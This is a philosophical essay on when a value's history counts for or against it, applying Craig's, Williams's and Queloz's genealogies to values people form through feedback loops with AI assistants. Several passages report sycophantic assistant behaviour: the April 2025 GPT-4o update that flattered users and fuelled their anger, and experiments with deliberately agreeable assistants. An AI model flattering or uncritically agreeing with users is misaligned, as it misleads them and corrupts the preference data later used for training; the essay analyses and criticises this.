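# Vindicating genealogies as a design criterion for human–AI value formation

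## How the history of a value can count for or against it

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how a value, concept or practice came about, or could have come about. Some genealogies lower confidence in the thing they explain. Friedrich Nietzsche traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak towards the strong, and he meant to discredit it. Other genealogies, which philosophers call vindicatory, raise confidence. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke each told a story about how the state arose, meant to justify a form of government as well as explain it.

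AI gives this old topic a practical use. People increasingly form their values in exchanges with AI systems, and developers then train those systems on the values people express. Anyone who designs or lives within such a process has an interest in whether learning its full, true history would make a person trust the resulting values more or less. The answer depends on when a value's history counts for or against it.

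### The genetic fallacy

*Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* (Queloz, 2022) uses the term "genealogy" for documented history, conjecture about periods that left no records, and openly imaginary developments that begin from a "state of nature". Edward Craig's account of the concept of knowledge and Bernard Williams's account of truthfulness both start from imaginary communities in such a state. For values formed alongside AI, a documented genealogy should be possible, since ratings and conversation logs provide records.

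The standard objection to all such stories is that they commit the genetic fallacy, which is to infer a thing's worth from its origin. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of someone arguing that smoking bans are suspect because Nazi Germany restricted smoking. The argument fails because the evidence that smoking harms people is overwhelming and would have come to light even if the Nazi party had never existed.

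Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934, when the Nazis were condemning theories for their "Jewish origin". Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, recalls that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose theories were among those condemned, lost his post in Berlin in 1933. Writing from Istanbul, he insisted on separating a theory's origin from its justification, which was a way to defend good work against such attacks.

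But a general ban on reasoning from origins is too strong. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, takes the textbook case of the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamt of a snake devouring its own tail, came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring, and later confirmed the idea by experiment. The dream is irrelevant to anyone who has the experimental results. In other cases, though, the origin is evidence. If someone draws a marble from an urn without looking at it and learns that 90% of the marbles in the urn are white, that fact about where the marble came from is a good reason to think it is white. Similarly, if a source produces nine true beliefs for every false one, the fact that a belief came from that source is a good reason to think it is true.

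Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, puts the point as a set of argument forms. If a reliable process produced a belief, the belief is probably true. If the cat's being on the mat caused somebody to believe it is there, the belief is certainly true. Klement admits that this second form comes close to begging the question, because nobody can establish that cause without already knowing where the cat is. The sound forms all include a premise that connects the origin to the merit, which the smoking argument lacks.

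### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument supplies a connecting premise of the damaging kind. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the form:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person is not justified in holding the belief.

The history of a belief can count against it, most plainly when somebody settles what to believe by flipping a coin. The most famous example comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce, whom Sinclair quotes at length in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose that one pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. A woman who has always believed that he lost discovers that somebody once slipped her the second pill. Her belief is true, and the discovery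 doesn't show otherwise. But she no longer has a reason to hold it, since she would have believed the same thing however the battle had gone, so she now has to look it up.

McBrayer uses a fuel gauge to illustrate the difference between a belief losing its support and being wrong. A driver believes that her tank is full because the gauge reads full, and a friend inspects the gauge. If he finds that it works, she has more reason for her belief than before. If he finds a severed wire and a needle that swings freely, she has lost her reason and should suspend judgement. If he finds that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads full when the tank is empty, she has reason to believe that the tank is empty. Joyce's pill is like the severed wire. Successful debunking of that kind leaves the question open, and Kahane adds that it does not make the contrary belief any better justified.

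The causal premise also requires more than debunkers usually admit. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to a painful skin disease. Even if he did, the disease would not undermine those views if it only set him looking for reasons, and he found good ones that kept him convinced. A debunker has to show that the person did not later find good reasons that sustain the belief. Kahane distinguishes a real justification found afterwards from a rationalisation, in which the same bad influence also shapes the reasons. This distinction is harder to draw for values picked up from an AI assistant, because a person who wonders whether such a value is good can ask the same assistant, which may then shape her reasons too.

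The belief that Napoleon lost is either true or false, but it is less clear what a value would have to track. Kahane thinks that evolutionary debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes. Sinclair assumes only that moral judgements can be justified or unjustified, and that weaker assumption is enough here. On that assumption, debunking a value means showing that its cause had nothing to do with its merits, whatever those merits turn out to be. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) applies such arguments in roughly this spirit to the choice of values for AI systems.

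Srinivasan doubts that the strategy works at all for large bodies of belief. A critic tells her that she holds her feminist views only because of a leftist education, and that a different education would have given her different views. She replies that this misdescribes her method, which was to reflect on women's experience, including her own. There seems to be no way to settle which description is correct without first deciding whether the feminist views are right, so the critic assumes what he had to prove. His own standards of justification also have a contingent history. We can expect the same dispute over AI, with one side saying that the assistant talked a user into something and the other that it pointed something out and she saw it. Srinivasan's objection does much less for the woman who took the pill, because she has no rival description of her method to offer.

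### Histories that add support

The working fuel gauge is one case where a belief's history raises confidence in it. Srinivasan gives a simpler one: she believes she is standing in a lecture hall because she sees the lecture hall, and learning this supports the belief. Klement argues that origins support beliefs more easily than they refute them. A reliable source makes a belief likely to be true, but an unreliable source is usually haphazard, like a magic eight-ball that gives the right answer half the time. A belief's origin is evidence that it is false only if the source is wrong more often than chance, and such sources are rare.

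Someone must first establish that the source is reliable. We can check a gauge by measuring what is in the tank, but we have no such direct measure for values, so a history that vindicates them needs another link between origin and merit. Queloz finds one in human needs. If a history shows that a value serves an important practical need, a hearer who shares the need has a reason to keep the value. Whether a genealogy vindicates a value therefore depends on the values of its addressee, the person to whom it is told. An addressee who does not care about the need gets no reason from the genealogy to keep the value.

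### How people and assistants shape each other

The process whose history is in question here is a loop, and it runs as follows.

1. A developer trains an assistant on what people have written and on which answers they preferred.
2. Users talk with the assistant, and some of what they want and approve of shifts.
3. Users express their values, shifted or not, in ratings, choices, instructions and new writing.
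4. The developer trains the next assistant on those expressions and releases it to the same public.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle for both beliefs and values. Most of its steps are routine practice, but the influence on users is contested. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes criteria for identifying conversations in which an assistant shapes a user's sense of right and wrong. For example, the assistant might give confident moral verdicts or tell the user what to prioritise when it could have helped her clarify her own values.

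How much people change is less certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic assistant, built to agree with them and affirm their views. Others used a neutral assistant, a challenging one, or none. At the end, the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also a little less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70). These effects are small, but the experiment was short.

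By contrast, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with assistants that differed in how readily they agreed. The differences had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions. The two results are compatible if an assistant changes people's habits of seeking advice more easily than their political opinions. One would expect values to form over years, and neither study ran that long.

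Users' reactions can in turn shape the next model, and there is one well-documented case of this going wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a model more likely to produce highly scored answers, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of scores. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but trials with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI gave those results more weight and released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI blames a combination of several changes, including the thumbs data.

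### Why agreement proves little

Suppose that after a few rounds of the loop, people and their assistants agree about what matters. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because each has influenced the other's views. Derek Parfit, discussing attitudes that evolution gave to everyone, made the general point that if people would all have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that they all have it is no reason to think it justified (quoted in Kahane).

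Qiu and colleagues describe the coaching with a mathematical model in which a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity, each from private, noisy observations. An AI system pools everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent information, even though it already includes their own earlier estimate. They therefore count that estimate twice and become overconfident. The system learns the inflated confidence, and its next broadcast inflates it further.

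Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the system gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability that they converge on the truth is zero. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both weights are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The group will therefore end in error even if the people and the system each discount what they hear almost tenfold. Qiu and colleagues note that some forces, such as fact-checking, counteract this effect, and they concede that people tend to give less weight to each voice as a group grows.

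The model assumes there is a true answer, and for some values there may be none, but the double counting occurs either way. Developers treat preference data as independent evidence of what people want, and users treat the assistant as a neutral third party. But the data partly reflects the assistant's influence on users, and the assistant's responses partly reflect preferences users expressed earlier.

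Evidence that this happens outside a model is thin so far. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through a website, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what the users wrote. This variety fell among people talking to GPT-4 and rose among people talking to GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, it also turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test, though other measures gave a different result for one update. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

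A different model shows how a user and an assistant can keep agreeing even as their values become worse for the user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate users who each hold a set of values, V, and an assistant that keeps an updated estimate of those values, M, and draws the user towards it. A third quantity, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. The probability that a user relies on the assistant is exp(−γ‖V − M‖²), where γ is a positive constant, so it depends only on how closely user and assistant match, not on E. As long as the two stay close, reliance stays high, even if both have drifted far from E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. It follows from how they wrote the equation and is not a finding about real users, but the equation fairly describes any developer who tracks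 only approval.

Approval is a poor measure of quality. Naveed and Fain tested their assistants on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The assistant instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. The human participants found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. In the two experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. Naveed and Fain's openly sycophantic versions earned no higher ratings than the ordinary model, which is somewhat reassuring, but the ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic.

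### Two assistants and four conditions

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an assistant on its users' ratings for two years. In the frank version, the users come to value frank correction. They rate answers highly when those answers catch their mistakes, and each release catches more of them. In the agreeable version, the users come to value being agreed with, and each release agrees more readily. By the end, both groups are satisfied and would defend what they have come to value.

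Both versions are plausible. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three assistants and pick one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, often because it understood them best. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company could start with either sort of customer.

Most people will trust the frank users' value more, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. The two groups are equally satisfied and agree equally with their assistants, so neither satisfaction nor agreement can be the reason. The remark "You only value that because your assistant taught you to" is equally true of both groups, so if it debunks one value, it debunks the other. One could reply that candour is good and flattery is bad. That may well be correct, but it judges the values directly and doesn't rely on their history. For the history to count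 for one value and against the other, the difference has to lie in how each group came to hold its value.

Four conditions mark out where to look for it:

- The need condition: the value must serve a need that people have independently of the process that produced the value.
- The transition condition: holders of both the earlier and the later outlook must have reason to see the change as an improvement.
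- The power condition: acceptance of a value does not count in favour of a power if that power alone produced the acceptance.
- The sensitivity condition: the process must be less likely to produce a value that lacks merit than one that has it.

The list is compiled here from several sources. The need condition comes from Craig, Williams and Queloz's work on vindicatory genealogy, and the transition and power conditions come from Williams. The sensitivity condition adapts an idea from the debunking literature. As Sinclair explains it, a judgement is sensitive to the truth if the person would not have made it had it been false.

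In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as the problem of governing how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They want those changes to be coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation and empowering. These criteria clearly overlap with the power condition and somewhat with the sensitivity condition. However, they govern the influence while it is happening, whereas the four conditions concern whether the finished history would give anyone a reason to trust the resulting value. A process might manipulate nobody and still leave people with a value that serves no need they had before it began.

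## How Craig and Williams derive knowledge and truthfulness from human needs

Applying the need condition requires tracing a value back to a need, and two books show how. Craig (1990) asks in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* why people have a concept of knowledge at all, and Williams (2002) asks in *Truth and Truthfulness* why they care about the truth. Each imagines a community whose members need information, and tries to derive his answer from that need and a few plain facts about human life.

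### From good informants to knowledge

Philosophers have long tried to define knowledge by listing conditions, such as truth, belief and justification, that would fit every case of knowing and nothing else, but they kept finding counterexamples. Craig thought the project was flawed from the start and asked what people use the concept for. He drew on Williams's remark that philosophers think about knowledge like examiners, who already have the answer and want to see whether the candidate has it too. In ordinary life, someone who needs the concept usually lacks the answer and is looking for a person who has it.

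Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, reconstructs Craig's derivation in detail. Suppose that a woman needs to find out whether a bear went into a certain cave. Her own eyes, memory and reasoning take her some of the way, but she can't be everywhere, and someone else may have seen what she missed. So she needs an informant. A good one, for her, is

- likely enough to be right about the bear, given what she has at stake;
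- within her reach here and now;
- intelligible to her;
- willing to be open with her;
- able to convince her.

She cannot check directly whether he is right; if she could, she would not need him. She has to go by signs, such as whether he was standing near the cave, has been right before, and can give reasons. A concept that sorts people by such signs would be useful to her, and Queloz, following the philosopher Martin Kusch, calls it "proto-knowledge". The concept serves only her own needs, so it excludes a man who saw the bear but speaks only a foreign language, because he cannot help her.

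Craig then describes objectivisation, his term for the process in which people remove from the concept whatever depends on who is asking. The woman will need information tomorrow and in other places, so it helps her to notice people who are useless to her now but may be useful later. She also has reason to help her neighbours, whose needs differ from hers, because they may return the favour. The man by the cave is the right informant for a neighbour who speaks his language, but she can send the neighbour to him only if she can think about him in a way that ignores her own limitations. She will want to rely on her neighbours' recommendations too, which works only if they apply roughly the same standard as she does. On a joint hunt, she need not have the information herself, as long as somebody in the party has it.

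The result is the idea of someone who is likely enough to be right for anybody's purposes, whether or not he is nearby, intelligible or willing to talk. Craig's example is Luigi, who knows where he buried Mario's body even though he won't tell anyone and is therefore useless as an informant.

If an informant has to suit everybody, including people with a great deal at stake, the standard for knowing rises. The philosopher Peter Unger argued for scepticism on the basis that the standard rises until it is absolute. Craig replies in his chapter *Objectivisation and Scepticism. Unger's First Account* (1990) that no practical pressure would lead people to set it that high. A concept that nobody satisfied would be useless to the woman who needs to know about the bear.

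Nobody observed this community, so the evidence for the derivation is how much it explains. It explains rather well why the definitions of knowledge failed. Being in the right place, having a good record and being able to give reasons are all useful signs of a good informant, but none is indispensable. Even belief isn't, since pupils can learn the theory of evolution from a competent schoolteacher who privately rejects it. Checking for a sign that never fails would take people more time than the occasional mistake does. Philosophers who defined knowledge by one of these signs had each noticed something real about the concept.

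### Accuracy and sincerity

Craig looks at the exchange of information from the side of the person who asks, and Williams from the side of the people who answer. Williams argues against thinkers he calls "deniers", such as the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who doubt that truth has any value beyond the usefulness of beliefs that keep us out of trouble.

Williams thinks that the concept of truth is the same everywhere and has no history, since nobody could believe or assert anything without it, so he does not offer a genealogy of it. But people can lose their concern for the truth, for example about the distant past or politics. Williams uses "the value of truth" to mean the value of certain human qualities, which people show when they want to know the truth, find it out and tell it to others.

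Language requires some truthfulness. A child could not learn what "rain" means from people who used the word at random, and anyone who asserts something accepts "that's false" as an objection to it. But this minimum doesn't give anyone a reason to tell the truth on a given occasion. Liars depend on it too, because a lie works only where hearers expect the truth.

Williams therefore turns to what people gain by sharing information. Someone up a tree can see a predator that nobody on the ground can, while someone else remembers what happened here yesterday. Simply because people are in different places at different times, each benefits from knowing what the others have noticed. To pool information, people need to be disposed to get things right and to pass them on. Williams calls the first disposition Accuracy and the second Sincerity.

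Williams describes an accurate person as someone who wants her beliefs to follow the facts on any question she looks into, so that she accepts a claim if it is true and accepts its denial if it is false. To do this, she needs good methods rather than random guesses. Good methods are often not enough, so accuracy also includes the discipline to resist obstacles within herself. She may be lazy, stop looking once she reaches a belief she likes, or let a hope distort her judgement of the evidence. Williams is particularly interested in wishful thinking, in which a wish turns into a belief without her noticing.

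Sincerity, similarly, takes more than not lying. Williams discusses the story of Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river without recognising him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered that he was not far away, and rowed on. He had said nothing false. But hearers rely on more than the literal content of what someone tells them, so a contributor who exploits that reliance damages the pool much as a liar does. (Williams doesn't conclude that everyone is owed the truth, and persecutors are a good example of people who may not be.)

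### Why people must value truth for its own sake

So far accuracy and sincerity are valuable only for their benefits, many of which go to other people. That makes them easy to abandon. Suppose that checking whether a river crossing is safe takes a woman an hour, and that the information will save her and each of ten neighbours half an hour. If she checks, the group gains four and a half hours overall, but she loses half an hour. If she cares about the truth only when it benefits her, she will not check. She may guess and report the guess as fact, or, if she finds a good fishing spot on the way, keep quiet about it.

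Each person wants the others to be careful and honest but makes exceptions for himself, so the pool of shared information fills with guesses and self-serving omissions. People who realise this will stop trusting it. Queloz compares the problem to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts, but hares that one hunter could catch alone keep running past, so each hunter needs some assurance that the others will let the hares go.

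Fear of exposure discourages some lying, because people stop listening to a known liar. It does less to encourage accuracy, because nobody can easily see how hard another person looked for the truth before giving up. Williams concludes that no society can manage with a purely instrumental attitude to truth. If people think that finding out and telling the truth is good in itself, they have a reason to do it even when they have no other, and if this is generally known, others can rely on them.

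People acquire this attitude through encouragement, punishment and above all shame, including the fear of disgrace in their own eyes. But they can't acquire it merely by noticing that it would be convenient to have. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who imagined men who worship trees only because they are made of wood and can give no further reason for worshipping wood. Berlin did not know what such people could mean, and a proof that wood worship was good for them would hardly help him understand. People who value truthfulness likewise need to be able to say more about why they value it. They might connect it with honour, as the young Neoptolemus does in Sophocles' *Philoctetes* when he recoils from deceiving for gain, or with a refusal to manipulate people, as Kant did.

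Williams holds that these two requirements are together sufficient for intrinsic value. Something has intrinsic value if human beings need, or very nearly need, to treat it as good in itself and can make sense of doing so in terms of other things they value.

### Self-effacing functions

Queloz (2021), in the chapter *When Genealogy Is Called For*, gives the general name "self-effacing functionality" to what Williams found in truthfulness. A practice has a self-effacing function when four things are true of it:

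- The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of the people who engage in it.
- Their motives for engaging in it do not depend on its being useful in the case at hand.
- It would be unstable or useless if their motives did depend on that.
- They have these independent motives because the practice would otherwise fail.

Loyalty fits the description because a group gets the benefits of loyalty only from members who are not calculating them. Somebody who is loyal only when it suits him adds nothing when his interests agree with the group's, and he deserts when they differ. Queuing doesn't fit, because people stand in a queue for the very reason that they can see it settles who is served first.

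People can follow a practice without having its function in mind, and learning the function may or may not change their commitment to it. A community that keeps certain rules about food for religious reasons, without realising that the rules also protect its health, could learn this and carry on as before. But if a custom benefits a few people and harms everyone else, and most of those who keep it up have never noticed, their commitment is likely to end when they do.

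Williams thinks that truthfulness withstands this kind of explanation. A person who learns why her community needs people to value the truth for its own sake has learnt nothing discreditable about the value. She has also learnt that she can't keep the benefits without the attitude. If her confidence in truthfulness was wavering, the discovery should strengthen it.

### The charge that the value is merely useful

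The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing Williams's book in The New York Review of Books, accepts that truthfulness has intrinsic value but denies that the genealogy helps to show this. He argues that describing what a virtue is good for gives it only instrumental value. He suspects that the argument is a disguised utilitarianism, in which truthfulness is good because it increases human well-being. If so, Williams could have stated it in a sentence, without the state of nature. McGinn adds that explaining how stealing came about does not justify it.

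The point about stealing is correct, and it is why Williams's intended readers matter. They already want reliable information and care about truthfulness to some degree, but have begun to wonder whether that makes sense.

Queloz answers the main charge by saying that McGinn has confused the claim that truthfulness is valuable in itself with the claim that it is useful for people to regard it that way. The second claim is about an attitude and is compatible with the first. Williams would contradict himself only if he had said that truthfulness is *merely* useful, as a utilitarian would have to say, since utilitarians hold that only well-being is good in itself.

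Queloz elsewhere describes this difference as one between reductive and non-reductive genealogies. Both trace something people admire to something more ordinary. In a reductive genealogy, the admired thing turns out to be the ordinary thing in disguise, so that the search for truth, for example, is really a search for power. In a non-reductive genealogy, the ordinary thing gives rise to the admired thing, but the two remain distinct. James Watson admitted that a desire for fame drove much of his work on the structure of DNA, but he was still looking for the structure, because he wanted to be famous for finding it. Williams had little patience with the reductive move, which he traced back to the Greek sophists. Someone who claims that all argument is really force still has to distinguish persuasion from physical force.

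This resolves the contradiction and answers McGinn's complaint that the story is superfluous. Simply stating that truthfulness promotes well-being would not explain why people who are truthful for the sake of well-being are not reliably truthful. The story makes this failure easy to see because everyone in its imaginary community starts out with that motive.

The reply is less persuasive on what intrinsic value is. Williams says that something has intrinsic value if people need to treat it as good in itself and can make sense of doing so. Anyone who believes that some things are valuable regardless of people's attitudes will object that this leaves out the most important thing. Williams and Queloz reject that belief, but the genealogy doesn't refute it. The disagreement may not matter much here, because the need condition requires only that a history give people a reason to keep a value.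 Both sides can agree that a community that needs truthfulness has a reason to keep it.

Rorty objected from the opposite direction, asking in the London Review of Books how anyone could tell that people value trustworthiness for its own sake. If you ask them why it is good, they will say that society would break down without it, which sounds like an appeal to usefulness. But Williams's account allows people to answer that question, and requires that they be able to connect the value with other things they care about. We can judge better from their conduct than from their answers, by seeing whether they take trouble to find out the truth when it is of no use to them and tell it when silence would serve them better.

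Even if learning the function of truthfulness gives nobody a good reason to abandon it, some people might abandon it anyway, or use its function to excuse convenient exceptions they already wanted to make. Neither Williams nor his critics settle how many people would do so, which is a question for psychology. Someone can also value the truth in general without valuing it on a particular occasion. In his essay *Why Philosophy Needs History* (reposted in 2015), Williams points out that false beliefs are useful too, so usefulness favours truth only on balance.

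### What the fiction contributes and what history adds

Queloz compares the state of nature, an invented community used to defend a real value, to the physicist's ideal gas, whose particles escape most of the forces that act on real ones. No such gas exists, but the model isolates the basic behaviour that real gases share. Queloz (2019), in *From Paradigm-Based Explanation to Pragmatic Genealogy*, adds a second comparison, with explaining the shape of a car to someone who has never seen one. An animation could show a plain box changing shape to meet the driver's need to move about, see the road, stay dry and sit comfortably. It would not show how cars are actually built, but it would explain the design better than a tour of the assembly line.

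The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objected that no community could be as Craig describes. To tell someone, see or remember that something is so already seems to involve the concept of knowledge, so a group without the concept could not exchange information. Queloz grants this. Craig presents his stages one after another, but the pressures behind them act at the same time in real life, so Queloz infers that any human society would have had something close to our concept of knowledge from the beginning. In his account of truthfulness, Williams similarly imagined a phase in which our ancestors told the truth only for their own benefit. He did not believe this had happened, but wanted to show that such a phase could not have lasted.

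The risk is that a writer can invent a need to explain any practice. To guard against this, Queloz says the model should include only needs people have actually had, derive any further needs from those in plausible steps, and arrive at a practice we recognise. These restrictions are sensible, but applying them takes judgement, and a genealogy that meets them could still be wrong.

A story this general also leaves a lot out. It shows that people need some way of making sense of truthfulness, but not which way they found. It gives them a reason to be honest with those they cooperate with, but not with strangers, and no reason to care what happened five hundred years ago. Williams fills these gaps from history. In Homer's world, friends deserve the truth but enemies do not. More people came to be seen as deserving it when Rousseau and Kant connected truthfulness with moral equality. Around the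 time of Thucydides, Greek writers began to treat stories about the remote past as true or false in the same way as reports of yesterday. A reader of the state-of-nature story might have half expected those two changes, but could not have predicted that in the eighteenth century sincerity would grow into an ideal of personal authenticity, according to which people should express who they really are as well as what they believe.

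Rorty admired the historical chapters but had trouble seeing what connected them to the fictional ones. The best answer is that Williams is still adding needs to the same model, only now they are the needs of particular societies. Liberals, for instance, want to protect people from abuses of power, and this gives them a special need for truthful political history, even where it embarrasses them. (Williams also calls some histories vindicatory in a different sense, when people on both sides of a change could accept it as an improvement.)

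The method is older than either book. David Hume explained justice and property as remedies for the trouble that arises when people want the same goods, and Queloz counts him as a forerunner. A review of Queloz's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes this, arguing that Hume was seriously conjecturing that justice began among cooperating families, rather than telling a deliberate fiction.

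Miranda Fricker has since extended the method to include prejudice, which Craig and Williams had left out of their imaginary communities. Real people belong to groups and tend to disbelieve outsiders. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly believes that Ripley murdered her fiancé, but the victim's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition, so her information never enters the shared pool. A community that depends on shared information therefore needs hearers who correct for their own prejudices, and Fricker calls this virtue testimonial justice. It is still fairly rare, unlike the concept of knowledge, so Fricker uses her genealogy to recommend this virtue as well as to explain it. Queloz adds that hearers can also believe too readily, which lets falsehoods into the pool and gives experts more power than they have earned.

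For values that people form with AI assistants, the fiction of a state of nature helps to answer whether people without an assistant would have any need for those values. A company's logs would not show this, even if they showed in detail how its users came to hold them.

### Frank correction and agreement

In the hypothetical case, one group of users came to value frank correction and the other came to value being agreed with. The first group's value is easy to trace to a need people have long before they talk to an assistant. They need true beliefs about their health, money and work, but they are prone to the faults Williams lists, such as no longer looking once they like the answer, so it helps them to have someone who catches their mistakes.

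The user also has to care about being right when it brings her no immediate benefit, for much the same reason as in Williams's community. Correction is unpleasant at first, as Naveed and Fain's participants found, and useful only later, if at all. A user who welcomed correction only when she could feel the benefit would often rate it poorly. Since the company trains the next release on her ratings, she would make the assistant slightly worse for everybody while losing almost nothing herself. The ratings are also a shared pool, and users who care about being right even when correction is unpleasant keep that pool more reliable.

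The need, however, supports a concern for accurate correction. A user who came to enjoy being corrected regardless of accuracy would be one of Queloz's over-trusting hearers, and an assistant could please her by claiming to find mistakes she hadn't made.

Agreement is harder to judge than it looks, because it also meets needs that people already have for allies, encouragement and the sense that somebody understands them, which drew many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants to the sycophantic assistant. One could write a plausible genealogy for the value of agreement. In a small community, a neighbour who agrees with your plan will probably help you carry it out, so it makes sense to seek and welcome agreement.

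But that genealogy depends on the neighbour being able to say no. His agreement is informative because he would have withheld it from a bad plan, or from one he wasn't prepared to join. An assistant that agrees with everyone is useless as an informant, since its answer doesn't depend on whether the user is right, and it isn't an ally either. It can still provide comfort, which is a real need and may be the most pressing one for someone who is grieving or frightened. That need gives people a reason to value kindness and support, which an assistant can offer without endorsing whatever they say.

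Learning the full explanation for these values also affects the two groups differently. If the frank users learn that they value correction because people who do so make fewer mistakes, they gain another reason to keep valuing it. The agreeable users would learn that they value agreement because it makes them feel that someone has considered their view and backed it, and that their assistant would have agreed just as warmly with the opposite view. Many of them would lose much of the comfort, because it depended on taking the agreement for a judgement. Others would still enjoy the agreement, as people sometimes enjoy flattery they see through, but they could no longer treat it as a sign that they are right.

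## Queloz's account and its use in designing a process

When users learned what their values did for them, the frank users became more confident and many of the agreeable users became less so. Queloz builds his account of genealogy around the fact that a history's effect on confidence depends partly on who hears it. He also argues that people can use a genealogy to improve a concept they already have. If he is right, a designer can ask, before building a process of value formation, what it would need to be like.

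### The value, the need and the hearer

In Queloz's model of genealogy, the teller traces a value to a more ordinary need and presents this account to an addressee. If the addressee cares about the need, the account gives them reason to care about the value.

In April 2024 the journal *Analysis* published a symposium on Queloz's book, with comments by Cheryl Misak, Alexander Prescott-Couch and Paul Roth. In his reply, *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, Queloz (2024) compares telling a genealogy to making an invitation. The teller suggests that we value one thing, shows that valuing it creates a need to value another, and concludes that anyone who shares the first value need not worry about holding the second. The listener can decline by saying that she doesn't share the first value.

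Suppose the company with the frank assistant publishes its whole history, including that it trained the assistant to catch mistakes because customers who suffered from them cancelled their subscriptions. Three users can agree on every fact in this history and still react differently. One thinks that mistakes cost her money too, so she becomes more confident in frank correction. Another had thought of frankness as a form of respect and believes that nobody who respects people corrects them for profit, so he becomes less confident. A third uses the assistant only for fun and doesn't mind being wrong, so the history gives this user no reason to become more or less confident.

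Queloz would say that the second user has a normative expectation, which is a view about the origins a thing should have to deserve confidence, rather than a prediction about the origins it is likely to have. The political theorist Judith Shklar observed that origins can defame only because they can also glorify. Someone who never took pride in a value's supposedly noble origins loses nothing when those origins turn out to be ordinary.

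### Realistic expectations

Some expectations about the origins of values are so demanding that no true history could meet them. If truthfulness deserves confidence only when it comes from an eternal Form, as a follower of Plato might think, then any realistic history of truthfulness will undermine that confidence. The same is true of justice and kindness, so a person who keeps this standard while looking honestly into where values come from will end up with none. Queloz thinks that because this person cannot reasonably want to lose all her values, she has reason to give up the standard and instead distinguish good from bad among the origins that human values could actually have.

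Parents, teachers, novelists and advertisers have shaped everybody's values, often from mixed motives. A person who accepts some of those influences needs a better reason for rejecting an assistant's influence than that it came from an assistant. This is a problem for the equivalent view about AI, that a value deserves confidence only if no machine or company influenced it.

Queloz's argument is practical, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. It also leaves open how far to lower the standard. Someone who stops requiring that her values rest on eternal Forms can still require that they not come from deception. A company would prefer its users to expect very little, but the argument only gives users reason to lower the standard to a point where some values can meet it and others fail.

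### Using a genealogy to improve a concept

Queloz argues that a vindicatory genealogy can help with conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts, by showing what a concept does for us. We can then ask whether it could do this better, more often or more widely. Many philosophers think genealogy can help only negatively, by showing that people could have thought differently. We don't always need a genealogy to learn what a concept does. The biologist William Bateson wanted the concept of a gene in order to explain and predict inheritance, and he knew this without any history. A genealogy is more useful for the concept of knowledge, because people use that concept constantly but would struggle to list what it does for them.

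Queloz takes an example from Damian Cueni. Citizens of liberal democracies use concepts such as democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers to distinguish legitimate power from mere coercion. These concepts developed within states and only partly fit bodies such as the United Nations Security Council or the World Trade Organization. If people judge such bodies by the domestic standard anyway, they are unlikely to meet it. Cueni suggests working out what the concepts achieve for citizens within a state, then looking for ways, perhaps quite different ones, to achieve the same thing internationally.

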